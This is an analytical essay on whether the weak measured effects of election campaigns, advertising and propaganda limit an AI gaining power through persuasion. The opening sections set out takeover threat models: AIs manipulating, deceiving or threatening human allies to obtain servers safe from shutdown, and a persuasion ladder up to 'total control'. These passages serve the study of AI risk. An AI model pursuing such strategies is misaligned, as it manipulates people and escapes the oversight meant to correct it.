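# Small measured effects of mass persuasion as a limit on AI takeover by social skill

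## Why would weak mass persuasion limit an AI seeking power?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, or several acting together, gains control of society that humans cannot reverse. Writers on AI risk have described many ways it might happen, including hacking, new weapons and economic power. Another is persuasion, in which an AI talks people into giving it what it lacks, such as money, computers, followers and eventually political authority. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* treats this as a separate scenario, in which an AI relies on communication, social engineering and long-range planning.

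Political scientists and economists have measured how election campaigns, propaganda and advertising affect the people they reach, and they usually find that few change their minds. Sceptics think an AI seeking power would face the same limit. They argue that if parties and governments with huge budgets can barely move the public, an AI about as persuasive as the best humans is unlikely to gain power by persuasion. Whether that follows depends on how persuasive the AI is and how many people it would have to win over.

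### Social skill as a route to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, gain support and steer people toward the actions it wants. An AI would not need all six at the start, since one that was very good at AI research could build the social skill it lacked.

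Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with the superpower of social manipulation would, by definition, out-persuade every party, church and advertising agency put together. Measurements of what those bodies achieve therefore cannot set a ceiling on such an AI; at most, they give reason to doubt that the ability exists. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, questions an earlier step in the argument, from intelligence to power. He points out that brains grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might then have only the kind of advantage over people that an elephant has over a mouse, not the kind that a human has.

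Other writers think that an AI could win without being so far ahead. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, warns that a fairly "dumb" general AI might be dangerous if it had one crucial capability, such as social manipulation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drops the assumption of superior ability and estimates how many AIs with merely human skills there could be. Suppose that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to pay for more.

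In Karnofsky's account, AIs could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the AIs could work safe from shutdown. From there the AIs would make money and develop weapons. This plan doesn't require the support of a majority of voters, or even a large movement.

### The sceptic's argument

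The sceptic disputes a more specific scenario, in which an AI with roughly human social ability gains power by winning over the public.

1. To gain power by this route, an AI must persuade many people against their inclination.
2. The best-funded human efforts to do so move few people.
3. An AI of human ability would do little better.
4. So this route to power is closed, or at least slow.

The argument doesn't cover hacking, weapons research or the other superpowers, so someone could accept it and still think a takeover likely. It also depends on its first premise, and much of the evidence on that premise comes from the history of how demagogues and cult leaders gained followers and how many they needed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to a clever adult talking a child into something against the child's interest, and predicts that it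 would matter most where power is heavily concentrated. An AI there might need to persuade only a few powerful people.

Researchers have tested premise 2 more thoroughly than the others, through experiments on campaigning and advertising and studies of propaganda. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts yearly spending at perhaps ten billion dollars on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. In the essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes guesses tens of billions for propaganda but reports having seen no estimate that seems reliable. Even the lower figure supports the sceptic somewhat, because it suggests that the small effects of mass persuasion aren't due to a lack of effort or money. But most advertisers want people to pick one brand over a similar one, so their results are weak evidence about what it would take to change a conviction.

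Premise 3 extends the comparison from people to machines, so it depends on an unstated assumption about why human persuaders achieve so little. The limit may lie in the audience. Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to think so: our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from not being manipulated themselves, so there should be few easy tricks left for a stranger to exploit in a short conversation. Deliberate attempts to find such tricks, including the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the same idea to predict that AI will surpass us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion, because evolution selected strongly for persuasive ability and hardly at all for mathematical ability.

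Society as a whole may push back, as well as individuals. The post reports a sceptical friend's view that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". People notice strange happenings and adapt, whereas software stays open to a newly found exploit until someone patches it. Rivals are also always looking for the same openings. On this view, people would already have used any easy way to gain a following through talk, and others would already have opposed it. The author replies that some humans have taken over nations, so an AI could back several human candidates and drop the ones who fail.

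The other possibility, which Barnes raises in reply to the evidence of weak effects, is that persuasion is limited by how much time the persuader has with each person. A canvasser gets a few minutes at the door and an advertiser gets less. Friends and spouses shape our views over years of personal contact. No campaign can give every voter that much contact, but an AI could. Barnes describes a "companion bot" that a person would have an even chance of becoming attached to after some months, and that would influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. Barnes gave a 30 percent chance that such a bot would be feasible at least a year before AIs could plan strategically over long periods, and a 15 percent chance for a system that could get a forewarned stranger to trust it over all other sources. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up".

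If effects are small because audiences are hard to persuade, a better or more patient persuader should gain little, but if they are small because human persuaders lack time and skill, effects should grow as AI supplies more of both. Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders test this directly, as do those that vary the size of the model or how much it knows about the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is evidence against the idea that human experts are as persuasive as anyone can be, at least in typed conversation, and links the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. However, an AI could outperform experts and still have only a small effect.

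The conclusion, premise 4, combines a stronger claim, that mass persuasion is closed to an AI as a route to power, with a weaker one, that the route is slow. A closed route would be a real safeguard, but a slow one helps only if people use the time, and the delay may not matter to an AI that can wait for a crisis.

### From ordinary talk to total control

People who argue about AI persuasion often mean very different abilities. One essayist on AI risk ranks them, starting below human ability and then rising through five levels.

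| Level | What an AI at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Persuade about as well as a relative who badly wants something, or a good car salesman |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, so that some listeners give their lives to a cause |
| Personalized mass leader | Do the same with a great many people at once, fitting the message to each |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things wholly out of character, by means that seem incomprehensible |
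| Total control | Make a person do anything the human body is capable of |

Human-level persuasion means being as persuasive in each conversation as the best human persuaders, regardless of how many copies of the AI are running or how fast they work. The first two levels count as human-level. The personalized mass leader reaches more people and tailors its messages to them, but it need not be more persuasive than a gifted human in a single conversation. Superpersuasion means persuading far better than any human has, and it begins in earnest at the hypnotic level.

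The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the highest level of social skill is possible. He is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him commit suicide: "I don't care how good your words are. Words don't work that way." The essayist agrees, and would be surprised by any ability above the level of the personalized mass leader. Hypnotists seem to need willing subjects. An AI limited to text or sound may also learn too little about a particular brain to steer it, much as a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. Someone who shares these sensible doubts can still worry about the two middle levels, where an AI needs only abilities that some humans have already shown.

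Believers in superpersuasion argue that although no single salesman or cult leader can persuade everybody, most people are susceptible to some persuader. On this view, an AI with all their skills could be superhuman by choosing the right approach for each listener, without inventing any new ones. The argument assumes that the skills can be combined and that methods that work in person also work through a screen. Much of a human persuader's influence comes from what they can offer, such as a job, a romance or a place in a group, and an AI may be unable to offer any of these.

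Most of the measurements concern the lower levels, because researchers can randomly assign a canvasser or an advertisement but not a charismatic leader. Claims about charismatic leaders therefore have to rely more on historical evidence, including the claim that Hitler and Muhammad show how far social skill can go.

### Whether bribes and threats count

A second source of confusion is that some writers count blackmail and bribery as persuasion. This makes superpersuasion look much easier, because an AI that could uncover secrets or earn money would have obvious ways to make people comply.

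*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a playful experiment on Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money. The writer opened a question and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" unless persuaded by other users to settle it as "yes". A couple of hundred people traded on the outcome, and many tried to persuade the writer, using cat pictures and threats to eat large amounts of meat. One user threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer had estimated about a 20 percent chance of giving in, but did so after a month, mainly because of about $4,000 in donations to charity and one determined trader who had a side bet with his son.

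The writer then asked whether the AI or the money would deserve the credit if an AI had done the same thing with $10,000 from someone else. A commenter proposed cost as the test, since bribing more people eventually uses up the money, while talking to more people costs little. The writer also noticed that every push for "yes" provoked a push for "no", and called persuasion "thermostatic". Another commenter objected that peer pressure works the other way, because each person who joins in makes the next more likely to. One person's account of one wager cannot settle this disagreement, and the writer did not claim that it was rigorous.

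The narrow meaning of persuasion is the right one for the sceptic's argument. In *Persuasion*, a review of the evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) define persuasion as a message from someone with an interest in changing another's behaviour, excluding payment and coercion. This definition covers lies but not bribes or threats, so the weak effects of campaigning are not evidence that bribes or threats would fail.

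### How researchers measure persuasion

Nearly all the numbers come from three kinds of study. In a field experiment, researchers randomize who receives a message in ordinary life, for instance by having a campaign canvass some households and skip others. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, usually pay them to attend to a message, and compare their answers with those of people who did not receive it. A natural experiment relies on an accident of history or geography instead of randomization, such as hills that block a radio signal in one village but not the next.

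The simplest result is the average effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people randomly assigned to receive a message and people assigned not to. For outcomes measured as a share, such as turnout, the unit is the percentage point (pp), so a rise from 50 to 51 percent is 1 pp. Many survey experiments instead ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. One point on that scale is a small shift in mean agreement, and does not mean that one voter in a hundred has changed sides. Opposite changes also cancel out in an average, so a message that wins over three people and repels two counts as a net gain of one.

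Average effects are hard to compare, because some messages reach everyone and others hardly anyone, and some audiences agree already. To correct for this, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message moves to the desired behaviour:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares of those groups that the message reached. The term y0 is the share who would have done it with no message, so 1 − y0 is the share left to convince. When researchers can't observe y0, they use yC instead.

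Suppose a message reaches everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group, and raises support by 1 pp. If half the people agreed beforehand, the persuasion rate is 0.01/1 × 1/0.5 = 0.02, or 2 percent. The same 1 pp effect can also imply a much higher rate. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by 1 pp but reaches only a tenth of the voters, and 80 percent of them would have voted anyway. The rate is then 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent, which means the mailing moved half of the people it could have moved.

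A real case in their review shows how the correction can change a comparison. A women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues and others 12. Among infrequent customers, the extra catalogues raised the share who bought something from 33.9 to 36.7 percent, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Among frequent customers the gain was smaller, from 66.8 to 69.1 percent. But the persuasion rate was higher for the frequent customers, at 6.9 percent against 4.2, because fewer of them were left to convince. The calculation assumes that all the customers opened the catalogues, because nobody knew how many had, so the true rates may be higher.

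*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. The usual formula generally does not estimate that probability, and often overstates it. Such an error would make human persuaders look stronger than they are, which if anything favours sceptics of AI takeover by social skill. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also warn that the rate varies with the message, the audience and what people believed before.

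If the control group hears nothing, the gain in support equals e × f × (1 − y0), where e is the share of people reached, f is the persuasion rate and y0 is the share who already agree. Running more copies of the AI can raise e, but never above 1. With a persuasion rate of 2 percent and half the public already in agreement, one round of conversations with every person in the country gains 1 pp, however many copies take part. To gain 10 pp in one round, the AI would need a persuasion rate of 20 percent.

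Repetition could change this. If each conversation won over 2 percent of the remaining holdouts, fifty conversations would win over about 64 percent of the original group. That estimate is surely too high, since the most easily persuaded people would be won over first and some would revert between conversations. But an AI would not have to persuade anyone permanently. As Barnes notes, it is enough that people come to trust it above other sources and return before the effect wears off.

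## How many votes do political campaigns change?

In the 2024 election cycle, American candidates for federal office and for governor spent more than $5 billion on television and radio advertising and another $1.3 billion on Meta's and Google's platforms, according to *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026). Researchers have argued since the 1940s about how many votes such spending changes. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Joseph Klapper, who published *The Effects of Mass Communication* in 1960, became known for the view that campaigns have "minimal effects" and mostly strengthen people's existing leanings.

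By the 2000s many reviewers had abandoned this view. Some objected that two well-matched campaigns might each persuade many people without changing the result. Newer studies also seemed to show larger effects. But Kalla and Broockman (2017) point out in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that most of those studies did not randomize, looked only at primaries, or asked for people's opinions long before they voted. They re-examined the question with stricter evidence.

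### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman first collected 40 field experiments on how mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertisements affect Americans' choice of candidate. In each experiment, a real campaign decided whom to contact and what to say. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that this contact wins over about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. If half the voters contacted already supported the candidate, one in 800 would be a persuasion rate of 0.25 percent.

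The older canvassing experiments were too small to establish much, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national door-to-door canvassing organization. Voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, which made it hard for them to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated placebo message. For the political message, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. In most of the studies, the researchers compared later survey answers from people in the two groups who had come to the door.

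In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was about −0.25 pp, with a standard error of about 1 pp. Combining all the late studies of personal contact, old and new, gave 0.58 pp, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66 pp. The "zero" in the paper's summary is a best estimate, so a conversation might still gain a candidate 1 pp among the people who have it. That could decide a close race but is far from mass conversion.

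Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points, more than canvassing usually does. Kalla and Broockman estimate that its canvassers would have gained more net votes in the presidential election by getting supporters to the polls than by trying to persuade voters.

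### The two exceptions

Campaigns did persuade voters in general elections in two circumstances. One was when they contacted voters long before the election and opinion was measured soon afterwards. Four studies went back to the same voters later, and three of them also tried the same kind of contact again near election day.

| Campaign and method | Early contact, measured soon after (pp) | Early contact, measured near or after the election (pp) | Late contact (pp) |
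|---|---|---|---|
| State legislative candidates, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Rick Perry for governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate race, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

None of the figures in the last two columns differs reliably from zero. Kalla and Broockman think that an early message works by drawing attention to something voters weren't yet thinking about. Later, the press and the rival campaign bring up everything else, including which party each candidate belongs to, and voters return to their usual side. This account can't easily explain why the effect of the Perry advertisements disappeared within a week, many months before the election, so some of the decay is probably forgetting.

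The other circumstance was an unusually unpopular candidate or position, combined with an expensive search for the few voters who might switch. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator often disagreed with them. The letters made more of them aware of this and moved their votes by about 4 percentage points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. An experiment showed that the flyers attracted black voters to his opponent but put off white voters, so the group dropped many white voters from its lists.

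The third case was the 2016 presidential race in Ohio, where Working America used an earlier experiment to choose its targets and gained about 3 percentage points among the voters it reached. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. Even if they are real, the groups could not guess who would respond and had to pay for surveys or experiments to find out.

### Testing hundreds of advertisements

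Advertisements could have a small average effect but still work very well on some people and badly on others. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign. It tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments over 29 weeks, with 34,000 participants. Participants watched either one or two campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then answered a short survey.

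The advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 pp, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. Democrats did respond more to advertisements for their own side, but Republicans did not. The true effects on voting intentions had an estimated standard deviation of 2 pp, so even an unusually good advertisement would probably gain less than 5 pp immediately after viewing.

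Campaigns now run many tests of this kind themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the archive of one testing company, Swayable, for 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, all from Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. It includes every test, so campaigns could not withhold their failures or their most effective ads.

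Participants rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. In races below the presidency, the average advertisement raised the rating by 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, it raised the rating by 0.8 points. Participants gave these ratings in a survey right after watching the video, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in ordinary life.

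The effects also varied between advertisements, with a standard deviation about half the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues tried to predict which advertisements would be most persuasive from features that academics and consultants believe matter, such as anger, new facts, testimonials and high production values. Almost none of these features predicted persuasiveness consistently from one election to the next. A campaign therefore has to test its advertisements to learn which are best.

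The researchers simulated a typical Senate campaign to estimate what testing advertisements is worth. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per net vote, that each advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that each test participant costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 1,600 votes by testing, on top of the 5,000 it could win without testing. With $5 million, it would gain about 15,000 on top of 25,000. The campaign did best when it spent roughly 10 to 13 percent of its budget on tests. These estimates assume that, outside the survey, the differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion as their average effect, which nobody has checked.

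An increase of a third to three-fifths matters a great deal to a campaign in a close race, but it matters less to the argument about AI because the effect being increased is small. In the 2020 presidential tests, an advertisement three standard deviations better than average would have gained only about 2 points in the survey. An AI could write and test far more messages than any campaign, but this would gain it little if its messages were much like the ones campaigns already make. The archive can't show how well a very different kind of message would work.

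### Advertising in real elections

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Many small effects could add up. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) estimated the total effect from the results of more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018.

Their strictest method compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Such counties are often alike in other ways, but one may receive many more of a party's advertisements because its stations serve a different city. The researchers checked whether votes shifted with the balance of advertising. With this method, the estimated effect of 100 extra presidential advertisements was 0.018 percentage points of the vote. A simple comparison gave 0.158.

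The table shows the gain in a candidate's share of the two-party vote. The middle column gives the gain from airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months. The last column gives the gain from going from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage.

| Office | Gain from 100 extra broadcasts (pp) | Gain from an extreme swing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
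| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House of Representatives | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

Advertising does work, especially where voters know little about the candidates, and it can decide who wins. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote cost about $365 in presidential races and only about $125 in races for governor. At the presidential rate, a $10 million advantage in one state might gain 27,000 votes, enough to have changed the result in Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016.

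An earlier study by Spenkuch and Toniatti used a similar design on the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. According to Sides and colleagues, it found that a one-standard-deviation shift in advertising changed the two-party vote share by about 0.25 percentage points, close to the 0.22 in their own data. Spenkuch and Toniatti linked presidential advertising to which party's supporters turned out, but Sides and colleagues found little sign of this. They argue that if advertising worked through turnout, it would shift every race on the ballot by a similar amount. Because the shifts differ between races, they conclude that most of the effect is persuasion.

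These results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than the words "zero" and "works" suggest. An effect of a few hundredths of a point per 100 broadcasts is far too small for an ordinary field experiment to detect, and even the extreme swing in a presidential race is worth only half a point.

Online advertising seems no more effective. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized field experiment with digital advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times in all. Precinct-level results showed a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote, and the estimate was fairly precise. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that Allcott and colleagues studied Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 campaign and found that exposure to about 140 political advertisements had negligible effects on attitudes. However, most of those advertisements came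 from the user's own party, so few of them reached opponents. Digital campaigns may have more effect on turnout. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues that found targeted advertising affected whether some groups voted.

The 2025 paper also reports its own field experiment from the 2024 elections. Participants saw roughly 60 videos by five progressive-minded social media creators over five months. In one group about 20 percent of the videos were political, and in another about 77 percent. Even after five months, the shifts in policy attitudes and opinions of the parties were modest, though generally larger than those from the best-studied campaign methods. This lends some support to the idea that persuasion depends on time spent with a familiar source, since the 60 videos had a larger effect than the 140 advertisements. But the two studies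 differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

### Where campaigns persuade more

Campaigns change more votes when people can't rely on party labels to decide. Kalla and Broockman collected experiments on ballot measures, in which voters decide a policy question directly. In these experiments, contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 percentage points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). If half the voters already agreed, the persuasion rate was about 6.5 percent, roughly 25 times the rate implied by Kalla and Broockman's best guess for general elections.

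The average effect was higher in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, at 4.5 pp. This estimate is much less certain, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4 pp, because a few small studies found very large effects. The Philadelphia canvass is better evidence. Its effect was 11 pp after a week and about 9 pp in the last week of the campaign, though by then the sample was too small to rule out chance. An actor seeking power through elections might therefore do better to win a party's nomination than to convert the other party's voters.

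Almost all these experiments took place close to the vote, so they show that campaigns can change minds at that point but provide little evidence about whether the change would last for months. In the best-known case of lasting persuasion, Broockman and Kalla reported in *Science* in 2016 that door-to-door conversations had durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. In their later paper on campaigns, Kalla and Broockman cite this as a sign that better methods might be possible. Durably changing how someone feels about a group of people is an achievement, but it differs from getting a loyal Republican to vote for a Democrat.

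### Why so few people switch

Kalla and Broockman's main explanation is party loyalty. In a general election, the party label gives voters an easy way to choose, and Americans' views on race and policy now match their party more closely than they used to. Few people have strong reasons to vote for the other party, so campaigns have few such reasons to remind them of. The results on ballot measures fit this explanation, as do results from North Carolina. Flyers that canvassers left at the door there raised support for a candidate in a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court, while conversations about the presidential race at the same doors had no detectable effect.

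But Coppock and colleagues found that independents were no easier to move than partisans, and that advertisements worked no better in the primaries than in the general election. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, studied the primaries from 2000 to 2016 using polls of more than 800,000 people. They used television markets that cross state lines, where people in one state see advertisements meant for a neighbouring state that votes sooner. In an even race between two candidates, showing everyone ten more positive advertisements raised a candidate's share by 1.7 to 3.0 pp, and showing everyone ten more negative ones raised it by 0.4 to 4.1 pp.

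Two earlier studies of presidential general elections imply gains of 1.5 pp and of 4.2 to 5.8 pp for the same amount of advertising. Bird and Peress conclude that television advertising is no more effective in primaries, and perhaps somewhat less. If ads work no better without party labels, party loyalty can't be the main reason they have little effect. But this conclusion depends on which general-election estimate is right. Sides and colleagues calculate that a typical presidential broadcast reaches 3 or 4 percent of the local audience. Ten viewings per person would take about 300 broadcasts, which by their estimates gain less than 0.1 pp. Compared with that figure, advertising looks far more effective in primaries.

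Inattention surely also reduces what advertising achieves in ordinary life. Many people skip political news and throw campaign mail away, so a message can fail without anyone rejecting it. But inattention doesn't explain the weak effects in these experiments. Working America's canvassers spoke to voters face to face, and in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's study, more than 90 percent of those assigned to watch a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one.

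Voters may also already know what campaigns tell them. By the last weeks of a campaign, the press has repeated the main facts many times, and people who still don't know them probably don't care to. This would explain why late contact fails when early contact works, and why advertising has more effect in races for state treasurer than for president. It also suggests that new information, like that in the Oregon letters, would persuade more voters than familiar arguments.

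### Rival campaigns and the unopposed persuader

The remaining explanation is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. Suppose each advertisement changes the vote by an amount b, and one side runs A advertisements while the other runs B. The net change is b × (A − B). If both sides run the same number of advertisements, this is zero however large b is. A close, stable race between two rich parties therefore doesn't show what either could achieve alone, and it isn't evidence that persuasion is weak.

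Experiments avoid this mistake. A rival campaign doesn't know which voters the researchers assigned to receive a message, so it can't aim its response at them alone. The difference between these voters and the control group therefore measures b. Kalla and Broockman stress that they found effects near zero even though their method would have revealed two large effects that cancelled out. They also doubt that voters had already received too many messages to be swayed, since most voters in their study had no other persuasive visit. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck likewise found no clear difference in effects between people in battleground states, who see many more advertisements, and people elsewhere.

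The television estimates suggest that advertising would change few votes even if the other side's advertising did not cancel it. In races for governor, the average county received about 1,780 Democratic broadcasts and 1,790 Republican ones in the last two months, so their net effect was almost nothing. If the Republicans had run none and each broadcast had kept the same effect, the Democrats would have gained 1.0 to 1.5 pp. In presidential races, the average was 1,580 Democratic broadcasts and 1,170 Republican ones. The Democrats' advantage was worth about 0.1 pp, and it would have been worth 0.3 to 0.4 pp without any Republican advertising.

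This calculation keeps b fixed, but b probably depends on the opposition. Framing experiments reviewed by Kalla and Broockman show that emphasizing one side of an issue has much less effect on people who also hear the other side. All the late-campaign estimates come from voters who had heard both sides for months. Early in a campaign, when there were fewer competing messages, the same kinds of contact gained 3 to 6 pp. A persuader that met no opposition might keep that advantage and build on it, or the effect might fade within days without repetition, as it did for Perry's campaign.

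Field experiments on American campaigns can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they change what a few thousand people hear while the other party, newspapers and neighbours keep influencing them. An AI would face the same resistance as long as other people, or other AIs, were free to answer it. Estimating what it could do without that resistance requires evidence from places where one side controlled the broadcasts.

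## How much do propaganda and advertising change belief and behaviour?

Election campaigns last a few months, and rivals answer them. A television network, by contrast, can reach the same viewers every evening for years, and a dictatorship can also silence its critics and decide what children learn at school. If persuasion is usually weak because persuaders lack time or face opposition, its effects should grow as one side gains control of what people see and hear.

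### Buying attention

Advertisers control only the space they pay for. The online marketplace eBay used to buy places beside search engine results, paying for each click. In March 2012 it stopped advertising on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines to people whose search included the word "eBay". Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that the free search results brought back 99.5 percent of the lost clicks, which means eBay had been paying for visitors nearly all of whom would have come anyway.

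In a second test, eBay stopped bidding on searches for goods, such as "used gibson les paul", for 60 days in randomly chosen areas that made up 30 percent of its American traffic. The effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero. Blake and colleagues estimated the return on this advertising at −63 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −124 to −3, so eBay probably lost most of what it spent. Conventional methods, which compare spending with sales, had given a return of more than 1,400 percent. They overestimate the return because many of the people who click on an advertisement would have bought something anyway.

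The advertisements did attract new customers, and people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year bought more. Regular customers, who accounted for most of the cost, did not respond. Blake and colleagues think that search advertising informs people and probably doesn't persuade them. Their tests are therefore weak evidence about advertising that tries to change what people want.

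Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied television advertising for 288 brands of consumer goods by comparing neighbouring places in different television markets, as Sides and colleagues did for elections. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1 percent. For more than 80 percent of the brands, a little extra advertising cost more than it earned. But these were mostly large, established brands, and a new product might gain more.

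Firms can overspend on advertising for years without noticing, because the returns are very hard to measure. The economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao showed that many advertising experiments are too small to measure them usefully. Suppose that customers spend an average of $10 during a test, with a standard deviation of $100 because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If an advertisement costs 10 cents a person and half of each sale is profit, it pays for itself by raising average spending by 20 cents. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain, an experiment would need nearly four million people in each group. When a smaller test finds "no significant effect", the advertisement may have wasted money or made a healthy profit, so such results are weaker evidence against the power of advertising than they seem.

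Covert propagandists have even less control over their audience. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimate that posts from Russian accounts may have reached at least 32 million American users in the eight months before the election. They surveyed 1,496 users repeatedly and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds.

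Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts on Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign and changes in people's attitudes or votes. One percent of users received 70 percent of the posts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

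Eady and colleagues did not randomize who saw the Russian accounts' posts, and they could not tell who had read them. They studied only Twitter, and a summary from their research centre adds that the campaign may have had other consequences. Still, the posts mostly reached people who already supported the candidate the accounts favoured, and posts from domestic news outlets far outnumbered the Russian ones. A campaign like that would probably have failed no matter how well its staff wrote.

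### Owning a channel

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. Local cable companies adopted it at different times, often for reasons unrelated to local politics, such as the date a parent company signed its contract. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* treated this as a natural experiment. It compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox was available. The towns that got Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived. Nationally, the gain was about 200,000 votes, which was probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

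The persuasion rate is 3 to 8 percent when viewers include anyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week. It rises to 11 to 28 percent when they include only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour of Fox, because the same number of changed votes is divided among far fewer people. Even the lowest figure is about twelve times the rate implied by Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact in general elections.

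Some of the gain came from Fox raising turnout, especially in Democratic districts, where it seems to have brought conservatives to the polls. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by DellaVigna and Kaplan, therefore gives separate rates for Democrats who switched and for non-voters who turned out. Fox's effect had not faded by 2004. It was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which is consistent with competition weakening persuasion.

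In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found a serious flaw in DellaVigna and Kaplan's data. Nearly 40 percent of the towns counted as lacking Fox in fact had it. With better data, the same method gives a smaller Republican gain of 0.26 to 0.36 pp. Martin and Yurukoglu also tried a method based on channel numbers, since people watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65. Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 pp among the people who watched more because of it.

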